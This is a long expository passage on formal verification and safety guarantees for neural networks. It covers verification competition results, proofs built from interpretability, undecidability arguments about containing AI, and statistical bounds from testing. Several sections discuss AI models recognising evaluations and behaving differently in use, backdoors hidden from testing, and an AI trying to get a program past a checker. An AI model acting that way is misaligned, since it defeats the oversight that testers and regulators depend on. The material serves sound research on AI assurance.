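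Verification is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Researchers can translate a logical formula into a ReLU network that has an input violating the property being checked exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no program can. The result concerns only running time. The problem is still decidable, because an exact verifier for these networks always finishes eventually.

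### What each kind of tool guarantees

Given enough time, an exact solver either proves that the requirement holds for every input in the region or finds an input that violates it. Reluplex, one such solver, builds on the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. A ReLU consists of two linear pieces, so a simple solver could try every combination of pieces, which is up to 2ⁿ cases for *n* units. Reluplex instead lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

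Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five numbers describing the situation of the two aircraft, and outputs either advice to turn or "clear of conflict". They used Reluplex to prove, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course.

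Bound propagation is faster because it computes an upper limit instead of the exact maximum. The better versions use sloping lines where interval arithmetic uses constants. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never lies above the line (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) never lies above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines cancels *x* and gives *y* ≤ 1 without splitting. The same calculation bounds the sum of *k* copies by *k* in a single pass.

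The lines are not exact, however. At *x* = 0, the first line is at 0.5, while the ReLU returns 0. In a deep network, such gaps can add up until the bound is useless. The tools then use branch and bound. They split the region, or a single ReLU, into cases, calculate a new bound for each and discard the cases the new bound proves safe. For ReLU networks, this also gives an exact answer eventually. If a tool reaches its time limit first, it returns "unknown".

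Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee about a modified classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each and takes the most common answer. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, and the most common answer has a probability of at least *p*, with *p* above one half, then no change to the input smaller than *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*) can alter that answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual input values. For *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the limit is 0.58. In a small colour picture with 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1, an attacker within that limit could change one value by 0.58 or all of them by about 0.01.

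This works for a network of any size because the theorem doesn't depend on what happens inside the network. The operator must estimate *p* from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. If the network gives the same answer for 700 noisy copies of the input, *p* is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. The operator chooses the noise herself, so these samples don't have to resemble future use, as a self-driving car's test miles do. But each answer takes hundreds of runs, and the guarantee doesn't apply to the original network without the noise.

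### The 2026 competition

Every year the developers of exact and bound-propagation tools compete on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results. Thirteen tools took part, and the main track contained 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between groups of problems:

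| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone stays stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | Rewording doesn't change the label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice follows set rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | The plan nearly respects physical limits | 62 | 6 | 1 |
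| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes don't alter the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Mid-sized image classifier | 3.6 million | Tiny changes don't alter the label | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Changes to chosen pixels don't alter the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification has become faster. The aircraft collision avoidance problems originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 of them with a limit of under two minutes each, and the winner solved many in about two seconds.

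Researchers choose problems that suit the tools, so the 94% doesn't measure how much of what they would like to know about networks they can verify. They also often remove the easiest problems, but SuperSimple, a minimal tool meant as a baseline, still settled 46%.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a problem is. The winner proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters but left 77 of 200 unresolved for transformers with fewer than 80,000. Transformers, the design behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The properties also differ, since some of those for the largest network allow only a single pixel to change.

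A claimed proof in this competition is weaker evidence than a proof certificate. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a tool's report that a property holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers. The people who proposed these problems had already removed most of those with known counterexamples, and they warn that the rest may not expose an unsound tool. ACT's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that its proofs are correct. Another tool, SobolBox, got full marks on two groups of problems, even though it reports that a property holds after sampling the network and searching for its extreme outputs, a method its developer admits is unsound.

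Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had neither problem, although its developers had Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code write it over two months. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring proof certificates from the tools is a longer-term goal.

### Size or properties?

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 1,300 times as many as the largest network in the competition. Some openly published models now have around a trillion, and most leading developers don't disclose the sizes of their best models. Better algorithms and more computing power can narrow the gap in size, but researchers would still need to find a property worth proving.

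Most properties in the competition concern local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input don't alter the answer. If the network gets the original picture wrong, the proof shows that it also gets every slightly altered version wrong. The vision transformers in the table classify only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly.

Making a network more robust can also make it less accurate. Kaulen trained image classifiers for the competition to be robust and easier to verify. One of them classified 83.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, and provably still classified 66.0% correctly when every brightness value could change by up to 2/255. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, classified only 57.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, and provably only 35.5% under changes of that size.

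The proofs about aircraft are more useful because the networks' inputs are physical quantities and their advice has to follow rules that engineers can write down. But a proof may still depend on a world model hidden in the problem. The drone's stability proof uses a quantity that behaves like energy and has to keep falling, as in the argument about the weight on a spring. However, the proof represents the drone with another small neural network, trained to approximate the drone's movements, so it covers the real drone only if that approximation is good enough.

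The sentence filters come closest to the concerns about chatbots. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether she is talking to a robot, and the other handles medical questions. The researchers reworded each sentence in many ways, and a separate language model converted every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around these points, and the verifier had to prove that the filter gives every point in the box the same label. In 61% of the boxes, some points got a different label. Those points may not correspond to any real sentence, though, and a rewording that nobody thought of may lie outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

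The lack of suitable properties to prove is therefore the bigger obstacle. Nobody can yet formalise a requirement such as never helping a terrorist, so even a verifier with unlimited computing power could prove only narrower statements about a chatbot, such as that it never prints a particular password.

For these narrower statements, both size and the number of possible inputs do matter. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every text up to the permitted length. With 50,000 possible tokens (the pieces of words that language models read), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. To avoid trying them all, the verifier needs either a set of inputs with a simple structure or information about how the model works.

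### Proofs from reverse engineering

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used it to shorten proofs about model accuracy. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each proof gives a lower bound on the share of all possible inputs that a model gets right, rather than covering only inputs close to a particular one.

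There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This brute-force proof gives an exact accuracy, averaging 99.92%, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. The researchers then examined how the models work. A model gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

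Knowing this, Gross and colleagues could cover all inputs by checking only sequences with at most three different numbers and assuming the worst about their order. This proof needs about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. A shorter proof that relies more on their understanding of the model needs about 2 million operations but guarantees only 70.2%.

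The guaranteed accuracy falls because the explanation leaves out small contributions from each part of the network that look like noise. A proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. If there are 100 of them, each either +0.1 or −0.1 at random, their sum will typically be around 1 in size, but the proof has to allow for 10. The researchers call these contributions "structureless errors" and identify them as a key obstacle. In some versions of the proof, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003%, below the 1.6% that random guessing would achieve.

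This kind of theorem is more interesting than local robustness, but it concerns a task that a one-line program performs perfectly. In a deep model, each layer's errors would pass through all later layers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two further works on compact proofs and presents the method as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation allows a shorter proof or a tighter bound. That use seems more promising for now than proving that a large model is safe.

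### Attempts on language models

Verifiers have begun to produce results about real language models, but so far only about parts of them or individual prompts. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies facts about attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The certificates are based on only five samples and small changes to them.

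*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines a tool for seeing what a model is processing. The tool is a second network that imitates one part of the model and breaks that part's activity into features with readable labels. In one example, the features indicate that someone is culturing a pathogen, so an auditor would block the request. After a slight rewording, the features indicate workplace culture instead, and the auditor would let the request through.

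Ladner and Althoff calculated sound upper bounds on how far such an imitation can differ from the original when someone replaces words with synonyms. They reduced the bound for one layer of GPT-2 by about 90% by training the imitation with verification in mind. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next token in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym.

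Their certificates also don't cover the whole path from the text to the model's answer. The verifiers don't yet scale to the full model, so the researchers defined a separate region of possible values at each layer, based on the values that reworded sentences produced there. They didn't prove that every permitted rewording produces values inside those regions.

*BEAVER* (2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to a given prompt has a property that another program can check. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the verifier can calculate the exact probability of a whole response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. It explores responses one by one and tracks the total probability of those that satisfy the property, those that violate it, and those it hasn't finished exploring. If these totals are 90%, 3% and 7%, the true probability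 of satisfying the property lies between 90% and 97%. The range never widens as the search continues, and it contains the true probability whenever the operator stops.

This bound covers the behaviour of an entire model, which the layer-by-layer certificates can't do. But it applies only to the prompt in question, so an attacker can try another one. It also requires a program that recognises violations, which is easy to write for a leaked password but very hard for harmful advice. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to provide similar bounds for rare unsafe outputs.

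### Are floating-point numbers a fatal problem?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that model weights are completely intractable to reason about. He considers even a model with a few billion parameters far too large for formal tools. He adds that verifiers often wrongly treat a computer's numbers as real numbers, which makes their conclusions irrelevant.

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point format, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. A unit that computes ReLU((*x* + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216) should return 1 when *x* is 1, but because of this rounding it returns 0. If the computer did the subtraction first, it would return 1. The order of operations can vary between chips and software libraries, so a theorem about the formula might be false for the program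 that people run.

The competition has run into this problem. Its earlier rules allowed a small tolerance when the organisers checked counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it with an input just outside the permitted region, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required inputs to satisfy the specification exactly and ran every counterexample on a fixed version of the software. They acknowledge that an answer very close to the limit may still depend on how the computer carries out the calculation.

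A verifier can account for rounding in its proof. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding changes the result of an ordinary operation by at most about one part in 16 million, so the verifier can widen its bounds slightly at each step. If the widened upper bound is 1.0001 and the limit is 1.5, rounding cannot invalidate the proof. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the competition, say it is sound for floating-point numbers when it runs on an ordinary processor. They don't claim this for graphics chips, which let it handle larger networks.

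This answers the objection for small networks. Large language models, however, often use 16-bit formats, and in one common format a single rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. A verifier would have to assume the worst about billions of these errors, as it does about errors without structure, so its bound would probably be useless. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right about large models for now, but rounding only adds to a problem that verifiers would have even with exact arithmetic.

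## Do theorems about computation rule guarantees out?

Verifying a ReLU neural network can take exponential time, but an exact verifier eventually finishes. For programs in general, there are questions that no verifier can always answer, however long it runs. Several papers conclude from this that nobody can guarantee the safety of a highly capable AI.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

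In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

Suppose someone claims that a program, H, can determine whether any program stops on a given input. We can then write a second program, Contrary, which reads the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If H outputs yes, Contrary loops forever, and if H outputs no, Contrary stops. When Contrary runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's output. H is wrong about Contrary whichever output it gives, so it cannot do what was claimed.

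Running a program for long enough will confirm that it stops, if it ever does. But a program that is still running after a year may stop a second later, and no general method can identify every program that will run forever.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. According to Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which a computer can check by searching the text.

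To see why the theorem holds, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever deletes a file. We could then find out whether any program *p* stops by writing a new program that runs *p* in isolation, where *p* can't touch any files, and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when *p* stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for another property if we replace the deletion with behaviour that gives the program that property or takes it away.

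### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), published in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, replaced the deletion with an operation that harms humans. The paper describes a control program that reads an AI's program and the state of the world, predicts whether running the AI would harm anyone, and blocks it if so. It then constructs a program that runs an arbitrary computation in isolation and afterwards performs the harmful operation. This program does harm if and only if the computation stops, so no control program can predict harm correctly in every case.

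To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that such a machine can simulate any computation, that its input can be arbitrarily complex, and that its programming language contains an explicit operation that harms humans. They conclude that containing it is an incomputable problem. They grant the designers a perfect definition of harm, so their argument doesn't depend on harm being vague.

The theorem is correct, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. *On Controllability of AI* noted in 2020 that the proof works only for arbitrary programs. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk developed the same objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They pointed out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove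 or refute every mathematical statement. They added that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs as parts of itself.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted programs and rejected them. They argued that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty needs a language that can express any computation and the state of the world as input. In their view, this makes formal verification unusable for superintelligence.

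But a program can run any computation and still be provably safe. A web browser runs whatever programs websites send it, and nobody can predict whether some of them will ever stop. If the browser gives these programs no way to delete files, a proof about the browser can show that no website can delete a file, whatever its program computes. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on this when they assume that the arbitrary computation in their proof does no harm because it is isolated. The difficulty arises only when the result of the computation determines whether the harmful operation runs, and designers can cut that connection or add a check to it. This is much harder for an AI that can harm people in countless ways, because nobody can list all the connections. But that problem comes from the missing specification and world model, and has little to do with Rice's theorem.

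The paper also concludes that people will at best have to live with a small but positive error rate. It doesn't distinguish between approving a harmful program and refusing a harmless one. A checker can avoid the first error completely if people accept the second.

### A checker with three answers

Suppose that a checker has to judge whether programs that take no input ever delete a file. It can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "refused", and it follows four rules in order:

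1. If the program contains no delete instruction and cannot alter its own code, answer "safe".
2. Otherwise, calculate the range of each variable. If the ranges show that the program never reaches a delete instruction, answer "safe".
3. Otherwise, run the program in isolation for up to a million steps. If it tries to delete a file, answer "unsafe". If it stops without trying, answer "safe".
4. Otherwise, answer "refused".

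| What the program does | Checker's answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Prints square numbers forever | Safe, by rule 1 | Safe |
| Counts up from zero forever, and deletes a file if the count is ever negative | Safe, by rule 2 | Safe |
| Counts to a thousand and then deletes a file | Unsafe, by rule 3 | Unsafe |
| Counts to a billion and then deletes a file | Refused | Unsafe |
| Searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and deletes a file if it finds one | Refused | Unknown |

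The first two programs never stop, but the checker can still approve them. (The second is safe only if its numbers can grow without limit; in 32 bits, the count would eventually wrap around to a negative number.)

The last program comes from a preprint, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026). It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. They have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test anyone could run. If someone proves the conjecture, the programmer can attach the proof to the program, and a checker that accepts proof certificates could then approve it.

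The checker always finishes, and it is right whenever it answers "safe" or "unsafe". This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the checker sometimes refuses to answer. Its programmers can add rules to make refusals rarer, but they can never eliminate them. Whatever the rules are, someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, deletes a file if the answer is "safe", and otherwise does nothing. Either answer would be wrong, so a checker that is never wrong must refuse. The program then does nothing, which makes it a safe program that the checker cannot approve. The programmers could list it as an exception, but that would create a new checker, and someone could write a new program against it.

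Anyone who knows the checker is never wrong can follow this argument and see that the program is safe, even though the checker cannot approve it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) derive limits on AI systems that are both accurate and trusted in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. Pérez-Acle notes that their framework, like his, lets a system decline to answer. Such limits matter if people want a reliable AI to settle every question a person can settle, but much less for a gatekeeper, which only has to approve enough useful programs.

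How often a sound checker refuses programs depends on who writes them. Pérez-Acle generated all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. His sound checkers certified 98.2% of them under a rule against one forbidden operation and made no mistakes. Among 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, 1.6% broke the rule, and running them for 128 steps exposed every violation he could confirm. These rates are weak evidence about an AI trying to get past the checker, because it would not write random programs. A sound checker would still never approve a violation, though the AI could make refusals as frequent as it liked.

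Programmers already use checkers of this kind. The Linux operating system lets users add small programs to its core, and its verifier accepts only those it can prove safe. It therefore rejects some harmless programs, which programmers then have to rewrite in a form it can verify.

### Time limits and finite machines

Every real computer has finite memory. With *m* bits it has at most 2ᵐ states, so within 2ᵐ steps a program that runs without outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for real computers, but this has little practical use because even a tiny memory has too many states to check.

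A time limit helps more. If a program may run for at most *T* steps, anyone can find out whether it breaks a rule in that time by running it in isolation for *T* steps. The blockchain Ethereum, for example, limits the computation in every transaction.

Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and also answer well before the time limit on every program. He assumes that programs can refer to their own text and simulate other programs efficiently. His proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers well before the time limit, the program still has time to do the opposite, so the prediction is wrong. A checker that is this fast on every program must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

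The halting problem doesn't arise for a single pass through an ordinary neural network, which takes a fixed number of steps, or for a chatbot with a maximum reply length. It becomes relevant when someone gives the model tools to write programs and run them without a time limit.

In a 2025 paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports*, Melo and colleagues proposed avoiding undecidability by building AI that always halts. According to Pérez-Acle, they study restricted designs with fixed-length inputs, for which exact evaluation is possible. The limit on inputs is as important as the halting. For example, a program could take any even number above 2 and give a forbidden answer if that number is not the sum of two primes. It would halt on every input, but it would be safe only if Goldbach's unproven conjecture is true. If inputs have a fixed length, a computer could in principle test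 them all, but even short texts have too many possible versions to test in practice.

Another preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), objects that this only moves the difficulty. A developer can certify a single finite machine, but a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can certify a property across all finite machines. This is true, but a developer needs to certify only the machines it uses.

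### Which rules can evidence settle?

Pérez-Acle's main theorem concerns a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and must back each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The programs can perform any computation, with no limit on time or memory. He considers three rules separately: never perform a forbidden operation, never let the published output depend on a secret, and eventually answer every request.

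For the first rule, the gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until the violation happens, but no method can confirm every case of compliance. For the other two rules, no method can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every case of compliance either. For example, if one version of a report has stopped partway, the gatekeeper may be unable to tell whether the secret changed the report or the program is just slow.

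He explains the difference with a second theorem, which covers all rules about visible behaviour. Roughly, a general method can confirm that programs follow a rule only if a finite record of what a program has done is enough to prove that it follows the rule, whatever it does later. Such a record can prove that a program "publishes a signed attestation before acting", but not that it "never deletes a file", because the next step might delete one.

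Pérez-Acle recommends writing requirements in the first form when people need a universal guarantee. That is sensible for audit logs and permissions, but a program can publish an attestation and then do something terrible. The rules that matter most for safety are prohibitions. For these, regulators need proofs about individual programs and have to accept that the method will fail to prove some safe programs safe.

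### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof about one version of a system might not apply to the next. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* considers a fixed rule that turns each version of a program into the next. The paper assumes that what the next version does depends only on what the current one does, and that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. It also assumes that a program which never answers counts as unsafe both before and after the rule rewrites it. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status.

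The paper infers from this that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, but that doesn't follow. A translation program might add a word to its dictionary every night and contain no instruction that deletes files. Its behaviour keeps changing, but a short proof shows that no version will ever delete a file. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but the paper treats it as ruling out proofs about any program that keeps changing.

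A more capable system could improve itself under a separate checker that it cannot alter and that installs a new version only if it comes with a proof of safety. If the first version is safe, all later ones are too, although the system may get stuck when it can't find a proof. The paper discusses a similar arrangement, in which the system halts for a new check after each change, and objects that nothing guarantees the check is correct. A sound checker does guarantee that its checks are correct, as long as its own code and hardware work as intended.

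The paper also argues that only another general AI could supervise a general AI, and that the second AI would need its own supervisor, and so on forever. That may be a problem for a supervisor that has to work out for itself what the system will do. But a proof checker only has to check each step of an argument that the system supplies, which a simple program can do.

Another of the paper's theorems concerns verifiers that observe a system's behaviour on a finite number of inputs at each stage and approve it if they see nothing wrong. It states that a changing system can evade every such verifier while violating the requirement at every stage. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but the theorem doesn't cover a verifier that reads the code, as in the proof about the absolute-value program.

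According to the paper, no verifier for systems that don't change can be sound, complete and fast for every specification in a sufficiently expressive language. This result rests partly on a widely believed but unproved assumption about how much time certain problems take to solve. It doesn't rule out a verifier that sometimes refuses, because such a verifier gives up completeness.

### A challenge to individual proofs

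Buono (2026) claims in *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* that Rice's theorem can block even a proof about one program. His preprint is mainly about whether P equals NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. A proof that a particular program quickly solves one such problem, SAT, would imply that quick programs exist for all the others. Buono argues that the proof would thereby act as a general procedure for deciding a property of many different programs, which Rice's theorem forbids.

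The argument is mistaken because knowing that fast programs exist would not give anyone a general procedure for deciding whether a given program is one of them. Rice's theorem also concerns what a program computes, whereas speed depends on how the program computes it. Buono accepts that people can certify ordinary algorithms, such as a method for sorting lists, so most proofs about individual programs remain possible. His stronger claim gives regulators no reason to stop asking for such proofs.

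### What tests cannot identify

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, also a preprint, proves that if two possible models behave identically in all the tested interactions but differently elsewhere, no test based on those interactions can tell them apart. He assumes that evaluators see a model's behaviour in only finitely many interactions and that models can respond to signs that they are being tested.

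In his illustration, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the layouts in real use have them. An agent that takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't will pass every test.

The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro says he is not proving a universal impossibility. The theorem is useful because it makes clear what someone who relies on tests has to assume. According to results in cryptography, a model's supplier may also be able to hide a back door in it that no feasible amount of testing would find.

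Santos-Grueiro also derives a bound on how far behaviour in tests can differ from behaviour in use. If the two situations are equally likely and everything the model observes reveals *I* bits about which one it is in, the probability of any behaviour can differ between them by at most √(2*I*). One bit would let the model tell them apart every time. At 0.02 bits, the bound is 20 percentage points. That is cautious, since with the same information a model that never did anything harmful in tests could do so in at most about 4% of real cases. For the bound to guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point, evaluators would need to reduce the information to 0.00005 bits. That would be very difficult, because any question that users ask and testers don't is a clue.

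These results strengthen the case for proofs, since they limit what anyone can learn from a model's behavior alone. They don't apply to evidence from its code or weights, but for large models, that evidence is still hard to turn into a useful guarantee.

### What a legislator can infer

No test approves every safe system and rejects every unsafe one, so a law cannot require regulators to use one. It can instead require each developer to prove that its own system is safe, but the regulator will then refuse some safe systems for lack of a proof.

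Developers would reasonably worry that such refusals might be arbitrary. Pérez-Acle also proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can approve every program it must approve, and no forbidden program, if and only if there is a list that contains all of the former and none of the latter, and for which a computer can always decide whether a program is on it. A law could therefore promise developers approval for every program in a restricted format that makes proofs routine, but not for every safe program.

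The law would also need a deadline, because a search for a proof may never end. If the regulator refuses a system that has no proof by the deadline, the developer can't release it, even if it is safe. If the regulator approves it, the public bears the risk. Refusal preserves the guarantee, but it should not count as a finding that the system is dangerous. For example, the three-answer checker refused both a program that deletes a file after counting to a billion and one that is probably harmless.

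## Can a bound on the probability of harm replace a proof?

Where nobody can supply a proof, a regulator might settle for a bound on the probability of serious harm, such as less than one in a million per use. Developers could get such a bound from tests, from a statistical model of the world, or from an analysis of the network's inner workings. Relying on the bound would require quite different assumptions in each case, even if the figure were the same.

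### What clean tests can show

A system that fails each independent trial with probability *p* passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ. This drops to 5% when *np* is about 3, which gives the 3/*n* rule from the first section. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. If the system fails once, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

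A chatbot that answers a billion questions a day and fails on one in a million would still fail a thousand times a day. To show that it fails less than once a year, a tester would need about a trillion trials without a failure, which is three years of the chatbot's traffic.

Aircraft engineers have faced the same problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test flight-control software that may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Such software runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails, so testing one copy would take more than a million years to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

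Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to check whether programmers could avoid such long testing by extrapolating from the improvement after each bug repair. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. They also rejected running several separately written versions and assuming that these fail independently, because nobody can confirm by experiment that joint failures are rare enough. The versions may share a weakness, just as fog can obscure the view of two sensors at once.

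Testing is more practical for a system that receives few inputs and can process them quickly. Software that gets one input a month and handles it in a tenth of a second would, by their calculation, take only 16 days to test. Language models share part of this advantage because developers can run thousands of copies at once. But testers also have to judge whether each answer is acceptable. If a person needs a minute per answer, judging three million answers would take nearly 30 working years. Another AI could grade them faster, but the bound would cover only the kinds of harm that the grader can detect.

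### When tests stop resembling use

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are random draws from future use. Attackers break this assumption because they search for inputs that make the model fail. Even if only one prompt in a trillion gets a chatbot to help with a weapon, someone may find and publish it, and thousands of people can use it the next day. Ordinary users also change their habits, and a developer who updates the model has to start the trials again. Butler and Finelli note that a failure rate that varies over time takes even more testing, since the tester has to establish the rate for each moment that matters.

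Models that behave well only when they recognise a test are a worse problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour accordingly.

Clues could also come from a model's own internal activity. Researchers at LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, tested models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence of a passage, by switching off parts of it or adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used the first method, called dropout, during training, so a model might recognise training even when the text is the same as in real use. The experiment didn't test whether models behave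 differently as a result, but it suggests that making test questions more realistic may not remove every clue.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 30,000 of three million clean trials are informative about how it behaves in use, and the bound rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, there is no bound. The tester can't correct for this because she doesn't know what percentage of tests the model recognises.

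### A guardrail that assumes the worst plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that checks each action just before an AI takes it. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can miss a danger that only the correct theory predicts. If the committee always goes by the theory that predicts the most harm, it can't underestimate the danger, but a single far-fetched theory could block every action. The guardrail therefore ignores theories that the data have made very improbable.

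The guardrail gives each theory a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. The operator chooses an error rate *δ* and a cutoff *α*, which must be smaller than *δ* times the prior probability of the true theory. At each step, the guardrail ranks the theories by their current probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least *α* times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory predicts is at least as high as the true chance at every step and for every action. The guardrail blocks an action if this highest predicted chance exceeds a limit.

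Suppose that an AI agent looks after a company's servers and wants to delete an old folder. Three theories about the folder each have a prior probability of one third:

| Theory | Chance that a program reads the folder on a given day | Chance that deleting it does serious damage | Probability after 15 days without a read | Probability after 20 days without a read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | 0% | 0.1% | 66.7% | 73.0% |
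| Occasional use | 5% | 2% | 30.9% | 26.2% |
| Regular use | 20% | 60% | 2.3% | 0.8% |

The company wants 95% confidence, so it needs *α* to be below 0.05 × ⅓, or about 1.67%, and chooses 1.6%. Its guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of serious damage. After 15 days, "regular use" is still above the cutoff, so the guardrail uses that theory's figure of 60% and blocks the deletion. Averaging the three theories' figures, weighted by the theories' probabilities, would have given about 2.1% and allowed the deletion. After 20 days, "regular use" has fallen below the cutoff and the highest remaining figure is 2%, so the agent may delete the folder. If the company wanted 99% confidence, it would need a cutoff below 0.33%, and the agent would have to wait 25 days.

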